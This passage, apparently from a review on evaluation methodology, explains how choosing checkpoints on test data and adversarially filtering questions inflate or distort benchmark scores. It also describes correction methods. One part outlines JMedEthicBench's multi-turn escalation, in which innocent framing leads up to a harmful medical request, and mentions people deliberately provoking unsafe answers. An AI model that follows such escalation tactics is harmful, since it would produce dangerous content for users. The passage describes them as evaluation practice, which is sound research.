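For independent scores, these figures are upper limits. The top-scoring checkpoint's error can't be larger than the largest error among the checkpoints, and it is often smaller when the checkpoints differ in quality. A checkpoint that is far better than the rest will score highest regardless of luck, so its score is nearly unbiased.

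### Why neighbouring checkpoints give less

Checkpoints from the same run have correlated scores. Neighbouring checkpoints give the same answer to most pairs, and if the development set happens to contain many easy pairs, all the scores rise together. This shared error doesn't affect which checkpoint scores highest, and it averages zero across possible development sets. Chance can put the wrong checkpoint first only through examples on which the checkpoints differ.

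Let d be the share of examples that one of two checkpoints gets right and the other gets wrong. For equally good checkpoints, the difference between their two scores has a variance of d/N. Half of that belongs to each checkpoint, so if d is the same for every pair of checkpoints:

average excess = e(k) × √(d / 2N)

Let d be the share of examples that exactly one of two checkpoints gets right. If d is 10% for every pair among ten equally accurate checkpoints, the best score on 1,000 examples exceeds the true accuracy by about 1.1 points on average. If d is 2%, the excess is about 0.5 points. Independent checkpoints with accuracy near 50% would give an excess of about 2.4 points.

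Adversarial selection tends to increase d because it removes the items that every run gets right, which leaves a larger share of items decided by chance. In the earlier example of a pool with 1,000 items, every run got 800 items right and 100 wrong, and each of the other 100 was a coin flip. Two runs therefore disagree on about 5% of the pool. After filtering, about 150 items remain, 50 of them coin flips, and two new runs disagree on about 17%. On a 1,000-item test, the excess for the best of ten runs would be 1.4 points with items filtered this way, compared with 0.8 points without filtering.

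Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) prove in *SOTA or Luck?* that when several competing models are tied in true accuracy, the bias of the top score shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of questions. This holds however strongly the models' answers to the same question are correlated. Halving the bias therefore takes about four times as many questions.

### What a separate test set removes

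If researchers choose a checkpoint using one set of examples and report its score on another, luck on the second set does not affect the choice. The reported score is then an unbiased estimate of the chosen checkpoint's performance, and it still reflects any real advantage that checkpoint has.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much of the gain from picking the best checkpoint is real and how much is luck. They fine-tuned language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics or common-sense questions, in 75 runs with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. For each run, they split the test questions into random halves 200 times, picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and compared it with the run's final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the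 half used to choose it but by only 0.05 points on the other half, so nearly all of the apparent gain was luck.

The checkpoints appeared to differ, with a median gap of 3.5 points between the best and worst in a run, but a validation set may still fail to identify a better one. In 60 of the mathematics runs, Chang and colleagues also picked checkpoints by accuracy on about 300 separate validation examples. These checkpoints beat the final ones by 0.01 points on average, with an interval from −0.33 to +0.35. Checkpoints picked by validation loss scored 0.70 points below the final ones. A selection rule that beats validation loss may therefore be no better than keeping the final checkpoint.

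In one study of brain recordings, some of the gain from choosing the best checkpoint was real. Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, trained networks to recognise people's emotions from electroencephalography (EEG) recorded while they watched films. They saved 80 checkpoints per run and compared choosing among all 80 with choosing among five. They divided the evaluation recordings into two pools, chose a checkpoint on one and tested it on the other, then swapped the pools and averaged the results.

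The table shows how many points a graph-based network's accuracy changed when the checkpoint was chosen from 80 candidates instead of five, on three collections of recordings (SEED, SEED-IV and SEED-V). In the first experiment, the training and evaluation recordings came from the same session. In the second, the network trained on one session, and both pools came from a different session with the same person.

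| Data | Recordings used to choose | Other recordings |
|---|---|---|
| SEED, same session as training | +6.24 | −1.24 |
| SEED, new session | +8.06 | +4.47 |
| SEED-IV, new session | +7.95 | +4.27 |
| SEED-V, new session | +9.08 | +2.75 |

The gain disappeared on other recordings from the same session, but between 30% and 55% of it remained in a new session. A simpler network kept a clear gain on only one of the three collections. The two experiments also differed in the amount of training data and other details, so the change of session may not be the only cause of the difference.

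The remaining gain depended on choosing the checkpoint with labelled recordings from the same session as the final score. When Suo and colleagues used a third session to choose instead, having more checkpoints brought no clear improvement. The development and test sets of one Adversarial NLI round are related in much the same way as two halves of a session. Reporting the score on a separate test set therefore removes the inflation due to luck, but not an advantage that depends on the adversary.

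### Fifty held-out examples per round

In the 20-round NLI experiment, Wallace and colleagues held out 50 of the 550 examples in each round and used them both to decide when to stop training and to report validation accuracy. For a model with 80% accuracy, the best of ten independent scores on 50 examples would be almost 9 points too high on average.

The validation scores they report are much less exposed to this bias, because they are computed on held-out examples pooled from all 20 rounds and all three collection methods, up to 3,000 in total. The same calculation then gives an excess of about 1.1 points, or less if the checkpoints are correlated. Averaging over several random seeds, as they did for the final models, would not remove the bias, because selection raises the expected score of every run. But a similar bias would apply to all three collection methods, so it should mostly cancel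 out in comparisons between them.

Their main result comes from the separate test set of 979 expert-written examples, so it doesn't have this problem. The three methods ranked in the same order on the validation and test sets, and accuracy was slightly higher on average on the validation set. Reusing the held-out examples may have contributed to that difference, but the experts also meant their examples to be challenging.

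Small validation sets may have mattered more for the adversary. After the first round, each method had only 50 held-out examples of its own. If the researchers used only those to decide when to stop training, chance strongly affected which version of the model the writers faced next.

### Image models that get worse with more training

Checkpoint choice can also change the score a lot for reasons that have little to do with luck. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, studied image classifiers trained to withstand tiny changes to pixels. An algorithm rather than a person creates these examples. For each training image, it starts from a small random change and adjusts it step by step to increase the model's loss, while keeping the change to each pixel within a fixed limit. The model then learns from the altered image. Robust error is the share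 of test images that the model gets wrong after the same kind of attack.

| Dataset | Robust error at the end of training | Lowest during training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 45.6% | 39.0% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.4% | 43.2% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.6% | 71.9% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 85.5% | 62.7% | 22.8 |

On CIFAR-10, robust test error was lowest shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Robust test error then rose while training error kept falling. Ordinary image classifiers usually keep improving, or at least do not get worse, with longer training.

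The lowest error rates were selected using the test set, so they are partly due to luck. The effect must be small, because CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and the standard error is only half a point. Even choosing the best of 200 independent scores would understate the error by about 1.4 points, far less than the 8.2-point difference.

Rice and colleagues also measured the inflation directly with a smaller network. They held out 1,000 of the training images and used them to choose a checkpoint, which had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set. The checkpoint that did best on the test set itself had an error of 46.7%, so choosing on the test set lowered the reported error by only 0.2 percentage points. A validation set of 1,000 images was large enough because robust error followed nearly the same curve on both sets, and the early checkpoints were clearly better than the later ones.

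The choice of checkpoint had also distorted a comparison between training methods. Researchers generally regarded TRADES, a more elaborate method, as a substantial advance over standard adversarial training, but most of the apparent advance came from comparing the best checkpoint of TRADES with the last checkpoint of standard training. The published robust error for TRADES on CIFAR-10, 43.4%, came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. When they picked the best checkpoint of standard adversarial training, using the same network design and the same type of attack, its error was 42.3%.

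Large swings between checkpoints can also reflect real changes in the model. When the researchers added unlabelled images to the training data, robust error averaged 47.1% over the last five epochs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and the best checkpoint reached 40.2%. Sampling error on 10,000 test images is far too small to explain swings of that size, so the model must have changed from epoch to epoch.

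### An audit of intrusion detectors

Choosing the checkpoint on the test set made a much larger difference in *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026), an audit of software that looks for attacks in records of computer activity. These detectors represent programs, files and network connections as a graph and flag suspicious points in it. The audit found that the released code of two detectors, Orthrus and Velox, chooses a checkpoint by its performance on the test data, using the attack labels.

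The auditors trained 40 models of each detector on records from each of two computers, CADETS and THEIA, and saved seven checkpoints per model. The score in the table summarises how many attack campaigns a detector finds at each level of precision, and runs from 0 to 1. For the last column, the auditors took each model's checkpoint from the epoch at which the other 39 models had the highest average test score.

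| Detector and data | Checkpoint picked on the model's own test score | Final checkpoint | Checkpoint picked from the other models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthrus, CADETS | 0.526 | 0.280 | 0.257 |
| Velox, CADETS | 0.334 | 0.179 | 0.217 |
| Orthrus, THEIA | 0.565 | 0.274 | 0.311 |
| Velox, THEIA | 0.755 | 0.423 | 0.423 |

Using the final checkpoint instead of the one with the best test score lowered the results by 0.16 to 0.33, a drop of close to half in every row. The better detector on each computer stayed the same, but its lead shrank from 0.19 to 0.10 on CADETS and from 0.19 to 0.15 on THEIA.

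The selection rule had a larger effect on a second comparison. The auditors trained ten models with a graph neural network and ten with a simpler linear encoder. Both were meant to receive only the type of each item, such as file or program. When the auditors picked checkpoints by loss on attack-free validation data, the graph network had a large advantage. When they used the final checkpoints, or picked checkpoints on the test set, the two encoders' average scores were close. The validation rule had picked the first checkpoint for six of the ten linear models. The comparison doesn't show which encoder is better, partly because a bug gave the linear models information they were not supposed to have.

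The last column of the table helps explain why the intrusion detectors differ from the image models. On CIFAR-10, training had a good stopping point that could be found with a validation set. For the intrusion detectors, the epoch that worked best for the other 39 models was little better than the final one, and sometimes worse. Most of the best checkpoint's advantage came from picking a different epoch for each model.

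The small number of attacks probably made the choice of checkpoint noisier. On CADETS, only 46 of the roughly 357,000 items are attack targets under the labels Orthrus uses, so a few changed alerts can move the score a lot. Some checkpoints may also have been better at finding these particular attacks, and separating that from luck would require testing on further attacks on the same computers. The drop in score was smaller elsewhere. Across the audit's 30 main configurations, the final checkpoint scored lower in 26, with a median drop of 0.032.

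### Correcting the score of the winner

Two methods from 2026 try to correct statistically for selection. Both address choosing among models or prompts, but choosing among checkpoints poses the same kind of problem.

Xu and colleagues propose RULER, a correction for public leaderboards. It needs every model's result on every question, and works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the benchmark's questions, with repeats allowed. For a benchmark with 500 questions, the sample has 268.
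2. Rank all the models on this sample.
3. Subtract the winner's score on the full benchmark from its score on the sample. The difference estimates how much luck helped it win.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), where m is the size of the sample and N is the size of the benchmark, because scores on fewer questions are noisier. Subtract the result from the leader's published score.

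Two equally good models will have slightly different published scores by chance. In a full-sized sample, that gap would be about as large as the noise added by sampling, so the models would not behave like tied ones. The samples are therefore smaller than the benchmark, which increases the noise and makes the gap matter less.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, RULER lowered the score of two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. If all 173 entries had been equally good and independent, picking the best would have inflated the top score by nearly 5 points. The actual inflation is much smaller because most entries were not close to the top score, and models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Still, the 0.9-point correction is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025.

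Xu and colleagues tested the correction on 14 benchmarks by picking a winner on half of the questions and comparing its scores on the two halves. The average gap was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew each model's true accuracy, the correction reduced the bias from 1.41 to 0.21 points. The correction is less precise for any one leaderboard, since the typical error of the winner's score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. It can also overcorrect when the real differences between models are about as large as the noise.

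*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different case, in which researchers try many prompts for the same model and report the best. Its method, SIREN, starts with a shortlist of prompts from that search. It splits a fresh set of questions in half, using one half to give each prompt a weight and the other to measure the weighted average of the prompts' scores. It repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results.

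The experiment covered 11 language models on mathematics and law questions, with two ways of searching for prompts and four search budgets. The table shows the average difference, in points, between each reported score and a reference value.

| Questions and search method | Score of the best prompt | SIREN |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy (a prompt-optimising program) | +1.43 | −0.05 |
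| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 |

These figures make the correction look more successful than it was. They are measured against the expected result of SIREN's own weighting rule, which barely favours the better prompts. In the main experiments, a prompt that scored 5 percentage points higher than another got only about 5% more weight, so SIREN's score is close to the average for the whole shortlist. The best prompt can beat that average without any luck. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average errors were nearly equal, at 0.22 points for the best prompt's score and 0.24 for SIREN. SIREN may still suit researchers who want to know how a weighted choice among the prompts would perform, but these results are weak evidence that it removes a large winner's curse.

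RULER's tests are better evidence, because they compare the winner's score with its performance on other questions or with its known accuracy. Applying RULER to checkpoints would require the answers of every checkpoint the researchers considered, so readers can't make the correction if a paper publishes only the winner's score.

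## What does this selection do to scores for today's language models?

Several well-known tests of general-purpose language models use the same kind of selection as Adversarial NLI. Their makers tried candidate questions on existing models and kept the ones those models got wrong. At least one safety test did the reverse, keeping questions that existing models handled well. Either way, a new model's score depends partly on which older models were used to select the questions.

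### TruthfulQA and GPT-3

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, tested whether language models repeat common misconceptions. When they asked GPT-3 what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it answered that you may develop arthritis. They wrote their 817 questions in two batches, only one of which they filtered:

- **Filtered (437 questions).** They tried each question several times on the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and dropped those that it consistently answered correctly.
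- **Unfiltered (380 questions).** They used what they had learned from the first batch to write more questions that they expected people and models to get wrong, but did not try these on GPT-3.

People rated the truthfulness of each answer from 0 to 1. The table gives the average ratings as percentages. Lin and colleagues report the scores for all questions and for the unfiltered ones, and the scores for the filtered ones can be calculated from those.

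| Model (parameters) | Unfiltered | Filtered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion), used as the filter | 28.4 | 14.4 | 14.0 |
| GPT-3 (6.7 billion) | 25.8 | 21.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3 (1.3 billion) | 31.6 | 30.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-3 (350 million) | 37.8 | 28.8 | 9.0 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 28.7 | 23.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | 29.8 | 28.9 | 0.9 |
| UnifiedQA (2.8 billion) | 37.5 | 39.6 | −2.1 |

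The largest GPT-3, which served as the filter, lost 14 points on the filtered questions, while the other six models lost 3 on average. With this many questions, chance would often produce a difference of about 3 points for a single model. The smallest GPT-3 lost 9, so the filtered and unfiltered questions may also differ in ways unrelated to the filter. The filter removed only questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, so that model still scored above zero on the rest.

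Much of its disadvantage was specific to the instructions it received during filtering. When Lin and colleagues told the same model to avoid common myths and to decline to comment unless it was certain, it scored 59.5 on the unfiltered questions and 57.8 on the filtered ones. (A refusal to comment counts as truthful, which helps explain why both scores are so high.)

The filter also affected the paper's best-known finding, that larger models are less truthful. On all 817 questions, the largest GPT-3 scored 20.9 and the next largest 23.6. On the unfiltered questions, the largest scored higher, 28.4 to 25.8, although a gap that small could be chance. The broader trend does not depend on the filter, since on the unfiltered questions the largest GPT-3 still scored lower than the smallest, and GPT-J scored 28.7 while a much smaller model of the same family scored 38.4.

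Lin and colleagues also checked whether the questions were hard only because of their form. They turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words, for instance replacing "broomsticks" with "mops" in a question about what broomsticks can be used for. GPT-3 had answered that broomsticks can be used for flying, but it gave a sensible answer about mops. Larger models did better on the altered questions. This is good evidence that the original questions exposed a real weakness, even though the filter exaggerated it for one model.

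### Humanity's Last Exam started near zero by design

Phan and colleagues used a stricter filter for Humanity's Last Exam, and they cite Adversarial NLI and Dynabench among earlier benchmarks that filtered questions in several stages. Before submitting a question, a contributor had to test it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, one of OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering. The text-only questions were also tested on o1-mini and o1-preview. A short-answer question qualified only if every model failed, but a multiple-choice question could qualify even if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed.

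Elsewhere, the paper states the multiple-choice rule as requiring the models to do worse on average than random guessing. For a five-option question that one model answers correctly, the two versions agree if six models take part, since one in six is below the 20% expected from guessing, but disagree if four take part, since one in four is above it.

If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers also encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by altering the number of answer choices. The 50 best questions each won a prize of $5,000, and the next 500 each won $500.

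The table shows the scores that the paper reports for the text-only questions of the finished exam.

| Model | Took part in screening | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.3% | 88 |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.2% | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.3% | 83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% | 87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% | 82 |
| o1 | yes | 7.8% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no | 8.5% | 73 |
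| o3-mini (high) | no | 13.4% | 80 |

Phan and colleagues say these low scores are partly by design. The screened models scored above zero because a model's answers vary between attempts and the multiple-choice rule admitted some questions that models had answered correctly. The organisers chose not to remove questions that a model got right on a later attempt. They warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

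A score of 3% describes only the questions left after screening. On more than four fifths of the attempts to submit a question, the models did too well for it to qualify, so the low scores do not mean that the models could answer almost no expert questions. Some attempts may have been revised versions of the same question, and the paper does not report how often each model was right.

The scores are still evidence that experts could write many questions, across more than a hundred subjects, that defeated models beyond those used in screening. Grok 2 was not used in screening but scored about as low as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1, also not used in screening, scored less than a percentage point above o1. The larger lead of o3-mini probably reflects real ability in some subjects. It beat o1 by 18.6% to 7.4% in mathematics and by 15.3% to 6.9% in physics, but trailed it in the humanities,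 5.2% to 8.8%. If o3-mini had led only because questions weren't screened against it, it should have led in every subject.

Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. Phan and colleagues interpret the high values as a sign that models fail to recognise when they can't answer a question. Selection would produce some of this error even in a perfectly calibrated model. When such a model is 80% confident, it gets one in five questions wrong. On a test made only of those questions, it would still be 80% confident but would get every answer wrong. Models not used for screening also had large errors, so selection probably doesn't explain all of the error.

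Scores had risen a lot by 2026. In the *HLE-Verified* audit, GPT-5.2 answered 33.4% of the text-only questions correctly before any corrections. The exam has been public since early 2025, so GPT-5.2 may have seen some of the questions in training. The organisers keep a private set of questions to check for this.

Selection by chance cannot explain a rise of this size. The scores in the table came from new attempts at the questions, so they already included any gain from better luck the second time, and the screened models still scored below 8%. GPT-5.2 must be able to answer many questions that those models could not, whether through better reasoning, more knowledge or familiarity with the exam. But the rise of more than 25 points was measured only on questions that models of 2024 failed. On all the questions that experts tried to submit, the older models would have scored much higher, and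 the rise would have been smaller.

### SimpleQA required only one failure

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. The question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models and could keep a question if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the project, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Near the end, the researchers replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier, since a question could then qualify when only GPT-3.5 answered it wrong.

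Requiring one failure out of four is a much weaker condition than requiring four. The earlier pool of 1,000 items, only 100 of which depend on chance, illustrates the size of the difference.

| Items kept | Number left, on average | Score of a new, equally good run |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 85% |
| At least one of four runs failed | 194 | 24% |
| All four runs failed | 106 | 3% |

Every row uses the same model and the same original pool. Two benchmarks can therefore start at 24% and 3% even if the questions people first wrote were equally difficult.

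SimpleQA's first scores were indeed well above zero for the larger models:

| Model | Correct | Declined to answer | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 38.0% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 47.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 44.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 0.9% | 8.7% |

Wei and colleagues tested Claude models to check whether SimpleQA's questions were hard only for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did poorly, so they concluded that SimpleQA is probably hard for leading models in general. This is the right kind of check, and the result rules out the possibility that the questions are hard only for OpenAI's models.

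GPT-4o had more correct answers overall, but Claude was right more often when it gave an answer. Selection against GPT-4 could have contributed to Claude's lead on the second measure. Claude's caution could also have contributed, because a model that skips questions it is unsure about will usually be right more often on the rest. The published figures cannot separate these explanations, so they do not show that the comparison between the two companies' models is fair.

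The question writers had to discard any question that all four models answered correctly, which removed the questions GPT-4o would answer most reliably. Its score of 38% therefore also does not mean that it got most factual questions wrong in everyday use. Wei and colleagues found that models overstated their confidence on SimpleQA, and removing easy questions would have made this overconfidence look worse.

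### Adversarial NLI as a test for newer models

The Adversarial NLI scores of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 are too old to show how well the models of late 2026 perform. A much newer model is not especially likely to repeat RoBERTa's mistakes, so the selection should lower its score less. A high score would show that the model can handle examples that fooled the models of 2019, but not that it could handle new examples written to fool it.

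Wrong, ambiguous and outdated labels would keep even a perfect reader below 100%. But the pairs have been public for years, so a newer model may score higher because it saw some of them, with their labels, during training.

### A successor's gain on its predecessor's failures

Companies that release language models also use difficult cases to measure safety. OpenAI reports in a safety summary that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to challenging requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Some of these requests came from real use and others from people deliberately trying to provoke unsafe answers. The error rate on such requests is not an estimate of how often a model makes errors in ordinary use, where most requests are easier.

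If a company chooses test cases because an older model handled them badly, the comparison with its successor also becomes harder to interpret. Suppose that an older model receives 10,000 ordinary requests:

- It always handles 9,600 of them well.
- It has a 50% chance of failing on each of another 300.
- It always fails on the last 100.

The model fails on about 250 requests, or 2.5%, and the company turns these into a test. The model just happened to fail on about 150 of them that day, but it always fails on the other 100. Its successor can handle half of those 100 and is otherwise identical.

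| | Error rate on ordinary requests | Error rate on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, original answers | 2.5% | 100% |
| Older model, run again | 2.5% | 70% |
| Successor | 2.0% | 50% |
| Successor with 80 new failures | 2.8% | 50% |

The successor's error rate on these cases is 50%, compared with 100% for the older model's original answers. Rerunning the older model would have produced 30 points of that 50-point drop, because it would have handled half of the 150 unlucky cases well. Only the other 20 points come from real progress, which lowers the error rate in ordinary use by half a percentage point.

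In the last row, the successor also fails on 80 requests that the older model always handled well. This makes it worse than the older model in ordinary use, but its test score is unchanged because the test contains none of those requests. Rerunning the older model removes the effect of luck from the comparison but does not reveal new failures.

This example does not show how much of GPT-6 Astra's improvement was real. That depends on how OpenAI chose the requests, which models had failed on them, and whether it reran the older model.

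A test can also overstate progress if developers use it while they are still training the model. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety testing, on 9 September 2026, six days after publication. The revised alignment section identifies which evaluations OpenAI built after training and which therefore could not have influenced the choice of training data. OpenAI also added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

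### When a filter keeps what models did well

The filter in *JMedEthicBench*, a Japanese medical safety test, could raise scores instead of lowering them. Five models wrote 3,350 harmful questions based on 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association. Five other models, each from a different family, then answered them. The filter kept a question if at least two answers contained a standard refusal phrase, such as "I cannot answer". That left 1,935 questions, or 58%.

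The filter favors models that refuse often, because their refusals help decide which questions stay. Suppose two of the five models each refuse 60% of the candidate questions, the other three each refuse 20%, and all five decide independently. About 61% of the questions pass. On those questions, the two cautious models each refuse 78% of the time and the other three each refuse 29%. A sixth model that also refuses 60% of harmful questions, but took no part in the filtering, would still refuse 60% of the questions that pass. It would score 18 points lower than the two cautious models, even though all three are equally safe.

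Most real models will refuse a blatantly harmful question, so their decisions are not independent. An outside model would therefore also benefit from the filter, and its disadvantage would be smaller than 18 points. The final test also differed from the filter, because the researchers turned the questions into three-turn conversations that begin innocently and lead up to the harmful request. In one, the user claims to be studying the history of hospital management, then to be writing a television drama, and finally asks for a manual on denying treatment to uninsured foreign patients. Two other language models rated each reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

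The table shows how the five families that did the filtering compared with the three outside models.

| Family | Models tested | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |
| Outside models (Grok-4, GLM-4.5, Kimi-K2) | 3 | 6.17 |

The paper argues that a systematic bias should have lifted all five families above the outside models, and it did not lift them all. But the filter could favour some families more than others. If the Claude and GPT models refused most often, they would have shaped the test most and gained most from it. They would also have refused most often if they were safer. The table is consistent with both the filter's bias and a real difference in safety, and both may be true.

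The statistical tests are inconclusive. A comparison of the 15 models with the three outsiders found no significant difference (p = 0.30), but with only three outsiders, it could detect only a very large difference. A second method put the average advantage of the 15 models between 0.03 and 2.11 points. That range barely excludes zero but includes a substantial difference, whatever its cause.

Claude Sonnet 4, the only model used in both the filtering and the final test, scored 9.06, below Claude Opus 4.1's 9.36. The researchers count this as evidence against a filtering advantage, but it is weak because Opus 4.1 may simply be the safer model.

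The researchers also checked whether models scored differently on conversations written by a model from their own family. After adjusting for the average score of each model and each question, Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations written by a Claude model than on others. The differences for Gemini and Qwen were close to zero. This is evidence against the idea that models find their own family's attacks easier to resist. It provides little evidence about the filter, though, because every conversation started from a question that had already passed it. The paper acknowledges that some filtering bias may remain and recommends using people or fully independent models to choose the questions in future.

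## What should be measured and reported instead?

A score on an adversarially collected test set can mislead for several reasons, and each needs its own remedy.

| Fault | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The score depends on one adversary's mistakes | Attack every model separately, or use several adversaries | New writing for each model or adversary |
| Models may have caught up with people since the set was built | Compare the answers of people and current models | Thousands of human answers |
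| The examples do not represent the task | Add an ordinary sample, or build a representative set | Careful sampling and label checks |
| The chosen checkpoint's score is partly luck | Fix the selection rule and keep a test set untouched | Examples that nobody can use for development |

### Measuring how hard a model is to fool

Effort measures show how much work it takes to make a model fail. Along with the verified error rate, researchers can report the number of tries or the working time per verified error. Because writers attack each model directly, the score does not depend on the mistakes of an older model used to collect the examples.

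These numbers are comparable only if every model is tested under the same conditions. Suppose each try has a 50% chance of producing a verified error on half of the passages and no chance on the other half. Writers stop at their first success or when they reach the limit.

| Rule for writers | Verified error rate | Tries per verified error | Passages with a verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 tries | 14% | 7.2 | 48% |
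| Up to 10 tries | 8% | 12.0 | 50% |
| Up to 5 tries, skipping the hopeless passages | 50% | 2.0 | 97% |

The model is the same in every row, but a higher limit on tries per passage lowers the error rate because it adds failed tries on passages where no try succeeds. The share of passages with a verified error hardly changes with the limit, but skipping passages distorts that share too.

Real projects differ at least as much. In *Models in the Loop*, crowd workers fooled a strong question-answering model with 1.86% of their questions. In *longhorns at DADC 2022*, Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) report a 62% error rate, before the organisers checked the questions, against what appears to be the same kind of model. Their team included linguists, tested lines of attack in advance and could skip unpromising passages.

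Topic and practice also affect the success rate. Romero Diaz and colleagues, who took part in the same contest, succeeded with all four of their questions about science but only 8 of 23 about sports. One of them, working alone, went from a success rate of zero in the first session to 61% in the last.

Writing tools can greatly change a model's error rate, even when the model and the workers' pay stay the same. *Models in the Loop* gave some workers a second model that suggested answers, along with questions the first model tended to get wrong. In one such setting, the verified error rate rose from 1.86% to 9.46%, and the time per verified error fell from 81 minutes to 11.

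Comparisons between tasks are even less informative. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021) reports that it took about five tries and four minutes to produce each example that fooled a model answering questions about images. Those figures are slightly lower than the ones from round 2 of Adversarial NLI, but they do not show that the image model was less robust.

### A randomised comparison of two models

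*Models in the Loop* randomly assigned workers to different writing conditions, with passages from the same pool and equal basic pay. The same design could compare two models:

1. Freeze both models and record which checkpoint of each is in use.
2. Choose one set of passages and use all of them for both models, with different writers.
3. Assign writers to a model at random, without telling them which one it is. Give everyone the same training, screen, pay and bonus.
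4. Allow five tries per passage and no skipping. Record the time spent on every passage, including those where all five tries fail.
5. Have people who do not know which model was under attack verify the labels.
6. Compare the share of passages with a verified error, and allow for differences between writers when calculating the uncertainty.

If the true shares were 30% and 25%, a study would need about 1,250 passages per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes independent results, so differences in skill between writers would raise the number. The writers would produce more than 10,000 examples in total. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of Adversarial NLI at about $1.00 per example, and at that rate comparing two models would cost over $10,000.

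Researchers who add a later model would ideally have the new writers test one of the earlier models too, to check that they are as skilled as the original writers. A writer who finds one reliable trick can repeat it on many passages, so researchers should also report how many different kinds of error the writers found.

### AdvScore

AdvScore measures whether an existing test set is still harder for models than for people. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2025), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, base it on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of questions together. It treats models as additional test-takers. The chance of a correct answer is:

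P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

Here β is the skill of the person or model, θ is the difficulty of the question, and γ is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers. When skill equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%.

Three quantities then go into the score for each question:

- μ, the margin, is the chance of a correct answer for a skilled person minus the chance for a skilled model. "Skilled" means the average skill of those who are above their own group's mean.
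- δ measures how much the predicted chances vary among the most skilled people. It is meant to penalise ambiguous questions.
- κ rewards questions that separate skill levels sharply. Its definition uses the area under an information curve, which for this model equals γ, so κ = 1 − e^(−γ).

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

For example, if skilled people have a 70% chance of answering correctly and skilled models 50%, μ is 0.20. With δ at 0.10 and κ at 0.80, the question scores 0.33. A dataset's score is the average of its questions' scores, and a negative score means models do better than people.

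Sung and colleagues compared four datasets using answers from people and ten language models. AdvQA is their own set of 182 trivia questions, and TrickMe contains the Quizbowl questions that Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues collected. FM2 consists of claims to check against evidence, and most Bamboogle questions require combining two facts.

| Dataset | μ | δ | κ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
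| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

They also recalculated each dataset's AdvScore for every year from 2020 to 2024, adding models as they came out. TrickMe's score started highest and then fell sharply, while the scores for FM2 and Bamboogle were negative from 2022 on. AdvQA's score declined least. AdvScore can therefore show when a dataset has stopped being adversarial, as long as someone keeps adding new models. This comparison includes no models from after 2024, so it does not show whether AdvQA is still hard.

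The ranking of the datasets also depends on who answered the questions. Eight teams of trivia experts supplied some of the human answers for AdvQA, while crowd workers supplied all of Bamboogle's. Some of the difference in μ may therefore be due to who answered rather than to the questions.

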